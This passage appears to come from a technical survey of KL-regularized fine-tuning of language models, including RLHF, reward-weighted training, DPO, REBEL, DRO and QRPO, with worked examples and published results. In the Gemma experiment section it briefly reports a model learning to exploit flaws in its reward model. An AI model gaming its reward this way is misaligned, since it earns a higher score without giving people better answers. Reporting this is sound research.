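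These sample sizes apply to each state separately unless the network pools similar states. They also depend on whether a weight applies to a single action or to a whole trajectory. Suppose a task has 100 decisions and the target policy diverges from μ by 0.1 nats at each one. Estimating the target for a single decision takes a few recorded actions in that state. Weighting whole trajectories takes about 22,000 of them, because the divergence adds up to 10 nats over the 100 decisions.

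## Language models: weighted fine-tuning on whole responses

Weighted fine-tuning usually gives a language model's whole response a single weight, even though the model chooses the hundreds of tokens in it one at a time. As in the first section, the prompt is the state s and the complete response is the action a. The reference policy μ is the model before this stage of training, which has often already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers.

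### The objective in learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A second stage then trains the language model to maximize the expected reward minus β KL(π_θ‖μ). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty as protection against errors in the reward model, which the policy could otherwise exploit. The reward usually arrives after the last token, while programs spread the penalty over all the tokens. Token t costs

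β (log π_θ(a_t|s, a₁…a_t₋₁) − log μ(a_t|s, a₁…a_t₋₁))

These penalties sum to β times the log-ratio for the whole response, and the average of that log-ratio over the model's own responses is the KL divergence. The objective is therefore J(π) again, and its solution is the target policy, which is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this solution as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the target policy is the posterior. They argue that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best policy gives each prompt only its highest-scoring response, but a language model should usually keep a range of good ones.

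Their reading also separates choosing a target from approximating it. For a chatbot that must never curse, the target can be μ restricted to responses without curses, with no exponential. (The paper's printed formula swaps the 0 and the 1, which would keep only responses with curses.) One can then train a model to approximate the target, or sample from it by discarding unacceptable responses as the model produces them.

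Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not yet explain why expected reward rises during RLHF training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The target policy has this property if the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, the target policy gains σ²/β in reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This explains the observation only partially, because training does not have to pass through a series of target policies.

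*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several recent training runs that improved performance without the KL penalty (β = 0). In the paper's own experiments on mathematics problems, a smaller β improved accuracy and made training more stable. However, these experiments are not a clean test of the ordinary penalty, because the reference was often a sharpened version of the base model, and training toward that reference alone was unstable.

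### Fixed text, noisy rewards

Exponentiating sampled returns overvalues actions with lucky outcomes, as the bandit example showed. Text generation mostly avoids this problem because appending a token has only one possible result. If a program checks the final answer, a given response always receives the same reward, so exp(r/β) is its exact weight.

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains models to correct their own mistakes over several turns of conversation. It keeps the environment deterministic by answering every wrong attempt with the same short message. Real users would reply in different ways, and a helpful reply would then deserve some of the credit for a success.

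The problem returns in full when rewards are noisy. Korbak and colleagues collected agreement rates from published RLHF studies, in which two annotators agreed 68% or 72% of the time. Suppose every annotator gives one response a score of 7, while half give a second response 4 and the other half give it 9, for a lower average of 6.5. With one annotator per response and β = 1, the second response's average weight is (e⁴ + e⁹)/2 = 4,079, compared with e⁷ = 1,097 for the first, so training would favour the second by almost four to one.

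Yes/no labels are safer because the response with the higher approval rate always gets the higher average weight. If annotators approve one response 72% of the time and another 28% of the time, the first has the higher average weight at any temperature β. But the ratio of the two average weights stays below 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6, however small β is. Exponentiating the approval rates themselves at β = 0.1 would give a ratio of about 81.

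The remedy is to average the judgements before exponentiating, either by training a reward model on many of them or by collecting several for each response, which is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) studies the same KL-penalized objective when the learner can query a noisy judge only a limited number of times, and treats those queries as the main cost.

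### The target's next-token probabilities

A language model generates one token at a time, so it matters what the target policy looks like at a single token. Let W be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might complete a partial response. The target probability of beginning with a₁…a_t is then μ(a₁…a_t|s) W(a₁…a_t)/Z(s). Dividing by the same expression for the beginning that is one token shorter gives

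π*(a_t|s, a₁…a_t₋₁) = μ(a_t|s, a₁…a_t₋₁) × W(a₁…a_t)/W(a₁…a_t₋₁)

The normalizer Z(s) cancels. The quantity β log W is the soft value from the two-junction task, so each token's probability rises or falls with the change in soft value it causes.

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. It starts with trial and error in 80% of its responses, of which 10% are correct, and by setting up an equation in the other 20%, of which 60% are correct. At β = 0.5, a correct answer has weight e² ≈ 7.39 and a wrong one has weight 1.

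| Opening | Reference probability | Success afterwards | W | Target probability | Success afterwards under the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 0.80 | 10% | 1.64 | 0.58 | 45% |
| Equation | 0.20 | 60% | 4.83 | 0.42 | 92% |

Overall success rises to 65%. Part of the gain comes from choosing the better opening and part from better continuations after either one.

Computing W exactly would require every possible completion, but training on whole responses avoids this. Of 100 sampled responses, 20 would open with an equation, and 12 of those would be correct. Those 20 have a total weight of 8 + 12 × 7.39 = 96.7, out of 227.8 for all 100, which gives the same 0.42. Applying a single weight to each response therefore trains the model toward the right next-token probabilities on average. With few samples the training signal is noisy, because every token in a successful response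 gets the same weight, including tokens that made no difference.

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, prove a similar result for diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by removing noise in steps. When they select unfinished samples by their final reward, those samples follow the reference distribution multiplied by an average over possible completions. They also measured how early the outcome becomes predictable. In molecule generation, the average variance of a 0/1 stability reward was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left, so a partial sample from the first half revealed little about the final reward. The same may or may not be true of the first half of a written solution.

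Mittal and colleagues stress that sharpening each token's distribution differs from sharpening the distribution over whole responses, and the next-token formula also shows why. Suppose one opening has probability 0.6 and leads to three equally likely responses, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to just one. The second opening's probability becomes 0.16/(0.12 + 0.16) = 57% if we square the probabilities of whole responses and renormalize, but 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16) = 31% if we do the same to the token probabilities.

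### From weighted responses to filtering

Reward-weighted fine-tuning fits the model to the target policy by forward KL, as AWR does. The quantity to maximize for each prompt is

(1/Z(s)) E_{a∼μ}[exp(r(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s)]

One samples several responses per prompt from the reference model, scores them, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each response. All the sampling can happen before training starts, whereas PPO needs new responses from the current model throughout training. Mu and colleagues point out that generating these responses takes more compute as conversations get longer.

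With 0/1 rewards, the target policy's odds of success are exp(1/β) times the reference policy's. If the reference succeeds with probability p, the target succeeds with probability p exp(1/β)/(1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

| Reference success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% | 100% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| 80% | 92% | 97% | 99.8% | 100% |

As β approaches zero, the relative weight of wrong responses goes to zero, and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning on correct responses only. Correct responses keep their relative frequencies, so this limit selects the policy closest to the reference among those that always answer correctly. Setting β = 0 in the objective would make all of those policies equally good. The selected policy's KL divergence from the reference is log(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate, or 1.61 nats when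 p is 20%.

The success rates assume that the model fits each prompt's target, but in practice one network has to fit them all. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) drops Z(s) in a proof about a single prompt, where it has no effect, but then sums the weighted loss over many prompts, where dropping it changes how much each prompt counts. Under pure filtering, a prompt with an 80% success rate supplies 40 times as many training examples as one with a 2% success rate. Hard problems therefore have the least influence, even though they have the most room for improvement.

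Mu and colleagues keep the normalizer and estimate it from the sampled responses to each prompt, which gives every prompt the same average weight. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, every weight is 1 and the model learns to imitate them even if they are all wrong, whereas filtering would skip a prompt with no correct responses. With four samples and a 2% success rate, all four are wrong 92% of the time.

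Such uninformative groups can make up almost the entire dataset. When Fan sampled solutions to math problems from a small Qwen3 model with a 1,024-token limit, all the rewards were equal in 99.2% of the groups. Only 0.6% of the responses contained an answer the program could read. Turning off the model's long reasoning mode and doubling the limit lowered the share of uninformative groups to 60%.

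Rejection sampling reaches the same target policy without weights. Anil and colleagues restate the standard result that accepting each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward, yields exact samples from that policy. In the 20% example at β = 0.5, this keeps every correct response and 13.5% of the wrong ones, so 65% of the accepted responses are correct. It discards 69% of samples, and the discarded share grows when good responses are rare and β is small.

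Many programs instead sample M responses and keep the best one. Anil and colleagues show that the selected responses also solve a KL-penalized problem exactly, but with a different reward that depends on each response's rank. For the best of four with no ties, the weight is proportional to the cube of the fraction of reference responses that score lower. No response can become more than four times as likely as it was, however high its score. Selection also keeps one response even when all four are bad.

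### Responses from people or other models

The derivation assumes that the responses come from μ. If they come from human writers or a different model, the same weighted loss fits the target policy for that source. The KL penalty then keeps the fitted model close to that source, and no term in the loss keeps it close to the model it started from. Small weights may still help remove the source's worst answers, but β no longer sets the penalty for departing from the starting model, as it usually does.

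When the responses come from a source ν other than the reference model μ, multiplying each weight by μ(a|s)/ν(a|s) restores the intended reference. This ratio is seldom usable for long responses. If the reference model gives each token of a 300-token answer 5% less probability than the source does, the ratio for the whole answer is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 0.0000002. Answers with ratios closer to 1 would dominate training, so the effective sample size shrinks sharply. When humans wrote the responses, the ratio can't be computed because ν(a|s) is unknown.

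Fan uses this collapse to explain why many training pipelines begin with a short imitation stage. That stage moves the model toward high-reward responses, so that later samples overlap with the target. The argument is sound when the starting model almost never succeeds. But the experiment with the two token limits is weak support for it, because it started both runs from the same model and did not vary the imitation stage. It does show that training needs readable answers.

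### Learning from failures

Filtering discards every failed response, which contains information about what to avoid. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extends MPO to use these failures. The method, PMPO, starts from the expectation-maximization argument behind MPO. With yes/no labels, the ordinary M-step maximizes the likelihood of the accepted responses.

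They then use the fact that the accepted responses are all the responses minus the rejected ones. Maximizing likelihood on all the reference model's responses is the same as minimizing KL(μ‖π_θ). If a fraction f of the responses are rejected, the M-step is therefore equivalent to maximizing

−E_rejected[log π_θ(a|s)] − (1/f) KL(μ‖π_θ)

The first term makes rejected responses less likely, and the second limits changes to the probabilities of the other responses. If the KL coefficient is below 1/f, some rejected responses can have a negative total weight, and training would push their probabilities toward zero without a natural stopping point. At 1/f, the two forms have the same solution. PMPO replaces 1/f with an adjustable constant and adds the usual term for accepted responses.

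In most of the experiments, half the sampled actions counted as rejected, so 1/f was 2. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same coefficient when training on rejected actions alone. On simulated control tasks, learning from rejected actions required a coefficient above about 1, while learning from accepted actions worked at every value they tried, including zero.

The clearest numbers come from a robot-stacking task with a fixed dataset of 140,000 episodes. A value function labelled the actions in the first 40,000 episodes as good or bad.

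| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation plus accepted actions | 26 |
| Imitation plus rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues built this dataset with many bad episodes and few labelled good ones to make the effect strong. It shows that filtering can waste most of the available signal, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

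They also fine-tuned the small language model Gemma 2B on 500,000 user prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as accepted and the other two as rejected. Training on both accepted and rejected responses raised the reward faster than training on either kind alone, and was about as effective as DPO, a method that trains on pairs of responses. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the trained model to the original on held-out prompts. That preference weakened later in training as the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model, which the KL term did not prevent. This happened first in the version trained on both kinds of responses.

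### Weighted fine-tuning over several turns

DRIFT, Mu and colleagues' method, applies reward-weighted fine-tuning to repeated attempts at one problem. The reference model answers and, if it is wrong, receives the fixed message and tries again, until it succeeds or runs out of turns. A success on turn L has a return of γ^(L−1), minus a penalty for repeating earlier answers. With γ = 0.9 and no repetition, the return is 1 for a first-turn success and 0.81 for a third-turn success. At β = 0.5, their unnormalized weights are 7.39 and 5.05, compared with 1 for a failure.

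The derivation would apply this weight to every turn. Mu and colleagues train only on the last turn of each conversation, because the earlier turns of a successful conversation are all wrong answers, and a large weight would reinforce them. They describe this as an approximation, but it also makes DRIFT a form of filtering, at any temperature, on turns before the final permitted one. A conversation ends on one of those turns only if the answer is correct, so all the training examples from them are correct, and β affects only how much each example counts. Mu and colleagues report that DRIFT matches or exceeds multi-turn reinforcement learning while using about the same resources as supervised fine-tuning.

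Fan's version adds a teacher. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned from one with 14 billion, using reward-weighted training on its own responses. It solved 106 of 256 validation problems. Supervised fine-tuning on answers solved 100, and GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, solved 97. The original model solved 83, and preliminary training with the teacher had raised that to 91. Each method had a single training run, and Fan describes the results as statistically indistinguishable. The reported 95% interval for the lead over the best standard method runs from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points. Its midpoint is well below the observed lead of 2.3 points, and this discrepancy is unexplained. The results suggest that reward weighting is competitive in this setting, but they do not test plain weighted fine-tuning on stored responses.

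### Is PPO-style training the same projection?

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is a forward-KL projection of the target policy. Fan suggests that PPO-style training approximates the same projection, using responses from the current model. If so, the choice between the two methods would be a matter of convenience.

PPO-style RLHF tries to maximize J, which contradicts this, because the identity from the one-state derivation makes maximizing J the same as minimizing the reverse KL. Korbak and colleagues and Mu and colleagues both derive this identity for language models. Korbak and colleagues add that forward-KL training is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, because it averages over responses from the target. Fan does not prove the claim about PPO, and elsewhere limits the equivalence to the target, which the two methods do share, and the general form of the updates.

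The forward and reverse KL also share a solution if the model can represent the target exactly and training finds the best fit. Mu and colleagues use this to justify replacing the reverse KL with the forward KL, and they prove that the two are nearly equal close to the target. If the target's success rate is 65% and the model's is 60%, the forward KL is 0.0053 and the reverse KL is 0.0054. If the model's success rate is 20%, they are 0.48 and 0.43. Neither result covers a model that cannot fit the whole target, like the normal distribution in the two-peak example.

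Fan's experiments use cosine similarity to compare the directions in which different methods change the parameters of the 4-billion-parameter model. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Sampling | PPO and GRPO | GRPO and reward-weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference model | 1.000 in all three runs | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Not tied to the reference model | 0.11 to 0.36 | −0.48 to 0.44 |

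Two policy-gradient methods with the same rewards agree perfectly, but this is not evidence that either one minimizes the forward KL. The relevant comparison is in the last column, where the agreement is poor. The measurements cover three runs and only the last two layers of the network.

The low cosines do not prove the opposite either. At the start of training, when the model equals the reference, a 0/1 reward gives exp(r/β) = 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)r. The constant 1 contributes nothing to the average gradient, so for each prompt the expected update is parallel to the policy gradient. Fan says the disagreement arises because weighted fine-tuning learns from individual tokens, but the loss in the derivation weights all tokens in a response equally. Sampling noise in the imitation term, different weighting of prompts or different training responses could all lower the cosine. An experiment that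 changed only the direction of the KL would be more conclusive.

Korbak and colleagues mention earlier work in which generative distributional control, a forward-KL method, gave results comparable with those of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Although the mathematical distinction is clear, it is therefore uncertain how much it matters in practice for large language models.

### Forgetting old abilities

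One possible consequence is forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, treat supervised fine-tuning as forward KL and KL-penalized reinforcement learning as reverse KL. They study a model whose outputs are a mixture of two normal distributions, one for an old behaviour and one for a new behaviour. In the simplest case, the model already represents both behaviours perfectly, and training adjusts only w, the share of old behaviour.

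Forward KL on new data alone always drives w, the probability left on the old behaviour, to zero. If the two behaviours do not overlap, the loss is −log(1 − w) plus a constant, which rises with w. Reverse KL toward a mixture with 30% old behaviour has its minimum at w = 0.3. These objectives differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL, so the contrast is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it seems. Reverse KL toward the new behaviour alone is zero only at w = 0, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that forward KL retains exactly as much old behaviour as the training data contain.

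| Direction | Target has only new behaviour | Target has 30% old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w falls to 0 | w = 0.3 |
| Reverse KL | w falls to 0 | w = 0.3 |

In this model, whether the old behaviour survives depends on what the target contains, not on the direction of the KL. Reward-weighted fine-tuning on the reference model's own responses can therefore retain old behaviour, even though it uses forward KL. Fine-tuning on newly written human answers may not, because the implied reference is then the distribution of human-written answers.

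A KL penalty does not guarantee that a model keeps its old behaviours either. Suppose the reference model uses an old and a new behaviour equally often on a prompt, and the new one has a reward 1 higher. At β = 0.5, the target policy uses the old behaviour only 12% of the time.

The direction of the KL matters more to how training can fail. Reverse-KL training samples from the current model, so a behaviour that has become rare can be missing from a batch. If the old behaviour's share is 2%, a batch of 64 responses contains none of it 27% of the time, and the update then resembles training on new data alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan propose replacing part of each batch with stored examples of the old behaviour and correcting for the change with a probability ratio. With 10% stored examples, the chance that a batch contains none of the old behaviour falls to about 0.03%, and no correction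 factor exceeds 1.11.

They also study whether training distorts an old behaviour that the model already gets right. Under reverse KL, the pull on the old behaviour's mean shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviours move apart. The bound on this pull contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. This factor is 0.011 at δ = 6 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

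These results are theorems about mixtures of simple distributions that don't involve prompts. In a language model, old and new abilities often involve different prompts but share parameters. The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over the training prompts, so it does not directly limit changes in the model's answers to other prompts.

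## Language-model losses that invert the closed form

Reward-weighted fine-tuning turns each response's reward into an exponential weight. The closed form can also be solved for the reward:

r(s,a) = β log(π*(a|s)/μ(a|s)) + β log Z(s)

The reward determines how much the target policy raises or lowers a response's log-probability, up to a constant for each prompt. In the three-action example at β = 1, the log-ratios log(π*/μ) are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Adding log Z = 1.027 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

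A training loss can replace π* with the fitted policy π_θ and penalize any gap between the two sides of the equation. This needs no exponential weights, but log Z(s) remains, and computing it exactly would require summing over every possible response.

### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) remove log Z by comparing two responses to the same prompt. They derive the method in three steps.

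1. Assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response a₁ to response a₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A lead of 1 in reward then means winning 73% of comparisons.
2. Substitute the inverted formula for both rewards. Each contains the same β log Z(s), so it cancels, and the difference in reward is β times the difference between the log-ratios. For the third and second actions, that is 0.973 − (−0.027) = 1, exactly their difference in reward.
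3. Fit the policy by maximum likelihood on the recorded preferences. For a preferred response a_w and a rejected response a_l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(a_w|s)/μ(a_w|s)) − β log(π_θ(a_l|s)/μ(a_l|s)))

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. β times the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite preference scales both changes. This probability is 0.5 at the start, when the model equals the reference, and 0.27 once the margin inside σ reaches 1. If annotators prefer the third action 73% of the time, the updates for and against it balance at that margin, because 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.27 × 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this probability weighting can make the model degenerate.

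The balance depends on annotators disagreeing. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) places a variant called IPO in the same family. IPO replaces the logarithmic loss with (z − 1)², where z is the margin, so its minimum is at a finite margin even when the labels are unanimous.

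Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite order on the same task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, where DPO won 53.7% of comparisons and PPO won 67.4%. The models and implementations differed, so neither result settles which method is better.

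The later experiment also tested a third method, iterative DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but trains on newly generated summaries labelled by a reward model. Its win rate was 63.1%, so the new data and labels closed about two thirds of the gap without any change to the loss.

### Losses for numerical rewards

A preference label records which response was better but not by how much. When numerical rewards are available, a squared loss can fit the log-ratios to them directly. REBEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, still uses two responses per prompt so that log Z cancels:

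[(r₁ − r₂) − β(log(π_θ(a₁|s)/μ(a₁|s)) − log(π_θ(a₂|s)/μ(a₂|s)))]²

REBEL uses the current policy as the reference μ and replaces it after every round, as MPO does. On the summarization task with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL won 70.2% of comparisons and PPO won 67.4%.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues comes closer to isolating the value of numerical rewards. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same response pairs with DPO and with one round of REBEL. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates corrected for response length were 48.3% for REBEL and 44.9% for DPO. The uncorrected rates were 41.8% and 41.6%, so the size of REBEL's advantage depends on whether length is corrected for.

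DRO, the method of Richemond and colleagues, works with single responses. It trains a second network V(s) to stand in for β log Z(s) and minimizes

½[r(s,a) − V(s) − β log(π_θ(a|s)/μ(a|s))]²

With a fixed dataset, errors in V(s) can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the data contain only the third action, which is the best one, with a reward of 2. The correct value, 1.027, gives the action its target probability of 0.529. A value of 2.5 would give it 0.12, below its reference probability of 0.20.

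Richemond and colleagues prove that the exact policy and value are the only joint optimum if the data cover every response the reference model can produce. Real datasets fall far short of this coverage. If each prompt appears with one response, setting V(s) to that response's reward makes the loss zero without changing the policy from μ. As with AWR on one action per state, any learning then depends on the networks generalizing across similar prompts.

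The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a prompt can appear with several responses. DRO was compared with KTO, an earlier method for single responses that assumes one normalizer for a whole batch. With the language model PaLM 2 as judge, DRO won 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. In shorter runs, DRO beat the starting model 76.6% of the time with separate values within a batch and 72.1% with a single value, which supports not assuming a common normalizer.

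*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates log Z by sampling. Its method, A*-PO, draws eight responses per prompt from the reference model before training, scores them 0 or 1, and computes β log Z from the average of exp(r/β). Training then uses DRO's squared loss with one new response per prompt from the current policy.

The second stage is not literally a regression on the closed form, because the two stages use different temperatures, 0.5 for the estimate and 0.001 for training. For a prompt with a 20% success rate, β log Z is 0.41 at the first temperature and 0.998 at the second. Using 0.41 in the training loss sets a target log-ratio of 588 for a correct response, although a log-ratio of 1.61 on every correct response would raise the success rate to 100%.

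It can still work because the responses come from the policy being updated. In that case, the expected downhill direction of the squared loss is the gradient of J, since

E_π_θ[(r − V(s) − β log(π_θ/μ)) ∇log π_θ] = ∇J

for any V(s). The value is the same for every response to a prompt, so its contribution averages to zero. With β = 0.001, A*-PO is close to an ordinary policy gradient with a precomputed baseline and a very weak KL penalty.

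The main benefit is faster training. Brantley and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics in 11 hours, compared with about 20 for PPO and GRPO and 15 for REBEL. Its accuracy on the 500 test problems of MATH500 was 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for PPO, 73.2% for GRPO and 74.6% for REBEL. These gaps are small, because with 500 problems the sampling error of a single score is about 2 percentage points.

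Sampling works much less well when rewards have a wide range. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that estimating Z at β = 0.1 would take about 10^40 samples if rewards had a standard normal distribution. The criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives a smaller number, exp(50) or about 5 × 10^21, which is still too many samples to draw.

Their method, QRPO, avoids the problem by changing the reward. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

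Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77 for every prompt. The target policy therefore raises the probability of responses in the top 23% and lowers that of the rest, and it makes no response more than about ten times as likely as before. A handful of reference responses is enough for an unbiased estimate of the quantile, though Matrenok and colleagues found that using more improved results.

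The drawback is that the size of reward differences no longer matters. At β = 0.1, the target's KL divergence from the reference is 1.30 nats for every prompt, even when all responses are almost equally good. The original objective would have left the policy nearly unchanged on such prompts.

Matrenok and colleagues tested QRPO on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. All methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

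| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8% |
| SimPO, a preference method without a reference model | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

When the programs come from the reference model, fine-tuning on the correct ones is the low-temperature limit of reward-weighted fine-tuning. This fine-tuning made the model slightly worse here, but the comparison doesn't include exponential weights at a moderate temperature. DPO also outperformed REBEL, which uses numerical rewards, so using them was not an advantage by itself.

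*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the closed form, which it credits to the AWR paper, to learn a reward from expert answers. It chooses the reward whose target policy makes those answers most likely. Log Z does not cancel in this likelihood, but its gradient is an average over the target policy's answers, which can be approximated by sampling from a trained model. The resulting update raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of the model's answers. The final method replaces the derived reward with a critic that compares two answers and can rate them as tied. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 8.2 percentage points higher than the best alternative that did not check answers. Because the critic replaced the derived reward, this result does not directly test the formula.

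### Comparison with exponential weighting

Exponential weights give the intended target only if the data come from μ. The inverted formula holds for each response separately, so the training data can come from any source that covers the relevant responses. But the loss requires computing μ(a|s) for every training response, which is easy when the reference is a language model but not when it is the unknown behaviour policy behind a robot's dataset.

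A squared loss also removes the bias from lucky outcomes, because it fits the average reward. In the two-armed bandit at β = 0.1, the probability of the worse arm falls from 73% under exponential weights to 4% when log-ratios are fitted to sampled returns, the same as with exact Q-values. QRPO only partly keeps this benefit, because it transforms each noisy reward before averaging.

Losses that invert the closed form can lower a response's probability directly, whereas exponential weights rely on raising the probability of better responses. A squared loss on single responses lowers the first action's probability from 0.5 to its target of 0.179 and would raise it again if it fell further, whereas a plain negative weight would keep lowering it.

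However, pairwise losses can lower the probability of a response that the target policy makes more likely. At β = 2, the target policy takes the second action 32% of the time, up from 30% under the reference policy. But the second action is usually rejected when compared with the third, so DPO lowers its probability at first. Matrenok and colleagues make this point about pairs in which both responses are better than what the model currently writes.

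The data can also leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the three-action data at β = 1 contain only comparisons between the second and third actions. These comparisons fix the third action's probability at 1.81 times the second's but do not constrain the first's. Gradient descent from μ with a separate score for each action ends at probabilities of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33. The REBEL loss is then zero, although the expected reward is 0.83 instead of the target's 1.35. A policy that takes the first action, which is the worst, 90% of the time could also have zero loss. Matrenok and colleagues cite evidence that pairwise training often lowers the probability of both responses, which moves probability to responses outside the data.

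Knowing log Z removes part of this freedom. In the same example, it fixes the probabilities of the second and third actions at 0.292 and 0.529, so the first must have the remaining 0.179. For a language model, it would fix the total probability of all unrecorded responses but not how that total is divided among them. Exponential weighting on the same two actions gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64 and gives the first action zero, which is safer when unrecorded actions might be bad.

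DPO also leaves the level of the reward undetermined, since comparisons depend only on reward differences. The trained model's log-ratios can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts.

If the model cannot represent π*, the result of an inverted loss depends on which responses it trains on. Suppose a network must give the second and third actions the same probability. Weighted maximum likelihood on data from μ gives the first action its target probability, 0.18. Fitting the log-ratios with a learned value, on data where half the records are of the first action, gives that action 0.22 if 90% of the other records are of the second action and 0.15 if 90% are of the third. Training on the current policy's own responses follows the gradient of J, so it gives a reverse-KL projection, in which the first action has probability 0.19. These differences are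 small, but forward and reverse projections can differ greatly, as they did in the example with two peaks.

The guarantee for REBEL includes the same dependence on the data. Gao and colleagues bound how far the best policy from any round can fall short of a comparison policy. Part of the bound is proportional to √(Cε), where ε is the average squared error of the regression. C is the largest ratio, for any response, of its probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies the second response in each pair. C can be enormous for long responses, and then the bound guarantees little.

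### Behavior Preference Regression

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt apply REBEL's pairwise loss to offline control, where the behaviour policy is unknown. Their method, Behavior Preference Regression (BPR), first trains a model μ̂ of the behaviour policy. It then exchanges the usual roles of the two terms in the objective, so that log μ̂(a|s) serves as the reward and the reference policy is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). With λ as the price of the KL penalty, the solution is proportional to

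exp(Q(s,a)) μ̂(a|s)^(1/λ)

At λ = 1, which Srinivasan and Knottenbelt use for their main results, this is the familiar target policy at β = 1. Exchanging the roles therefore leaves the target unchanged at that value, but larger values of λ now flatten the behaviour policy instead of shrinking the Q-values.

BPR fits the policy differently. In each recorded state, it samples two actions from the current policy and compares their Q-values and their probabilities under the behaviour model μ̂. This model assigns each action an energy, with probability proportional to exp(−energy). It can represent several peaks, and its normalizer cancels between the two actions along with the other normalizers. Because both actions come from the current policy, the expected update follows the reverse KL. BPR can thus lower the probability of bad actions and settle on one of several peaks, but unlike weighted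 imitation, it needs a behaviour model and relies on the critic's values for untried actions.

The weighted-imitation methods in the comparison are implicit Q-learning and XQL, both of which estimate the value of the best recorded actions. The comparison does not include AWR, AWAC or CRR. ReBRAC, which combines a policy gradient with an imitation penalty, is included below for contrast. The figures are averages of the published D4RL scores.

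| Method | Nine locomotion datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.7 | 63.0 |
| XQL | 83.7 | 70.2 |
| ReBRAC | 88.5 | 76.9 |
| BPR | 91.3 | 82.8 |

BPR's lead over weighted imitation is largest in the two biggest mazes, where it scored 70 and 72 against XQL's 47 and 49. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt used the same λ throughout, but took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. XQL and ReBRAC had settings tuned for each dataset, and BPR also uses a different critic and behaviour model. ReBRAC's strong scores suggest that much of the lead over weighted imitation does not require the pairwise loss.

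A second test used critics that evaluate only the behaviour policy, as in one-step methods. BPR averaged 80.0 on six locomotion datasets, compared with 73.8 for the closed-form method of Li and colleagues. In the two largest mazes, BPR's scores dropped to 10 and 13, so its success there depends on repeated policy improvement as well as the loss.

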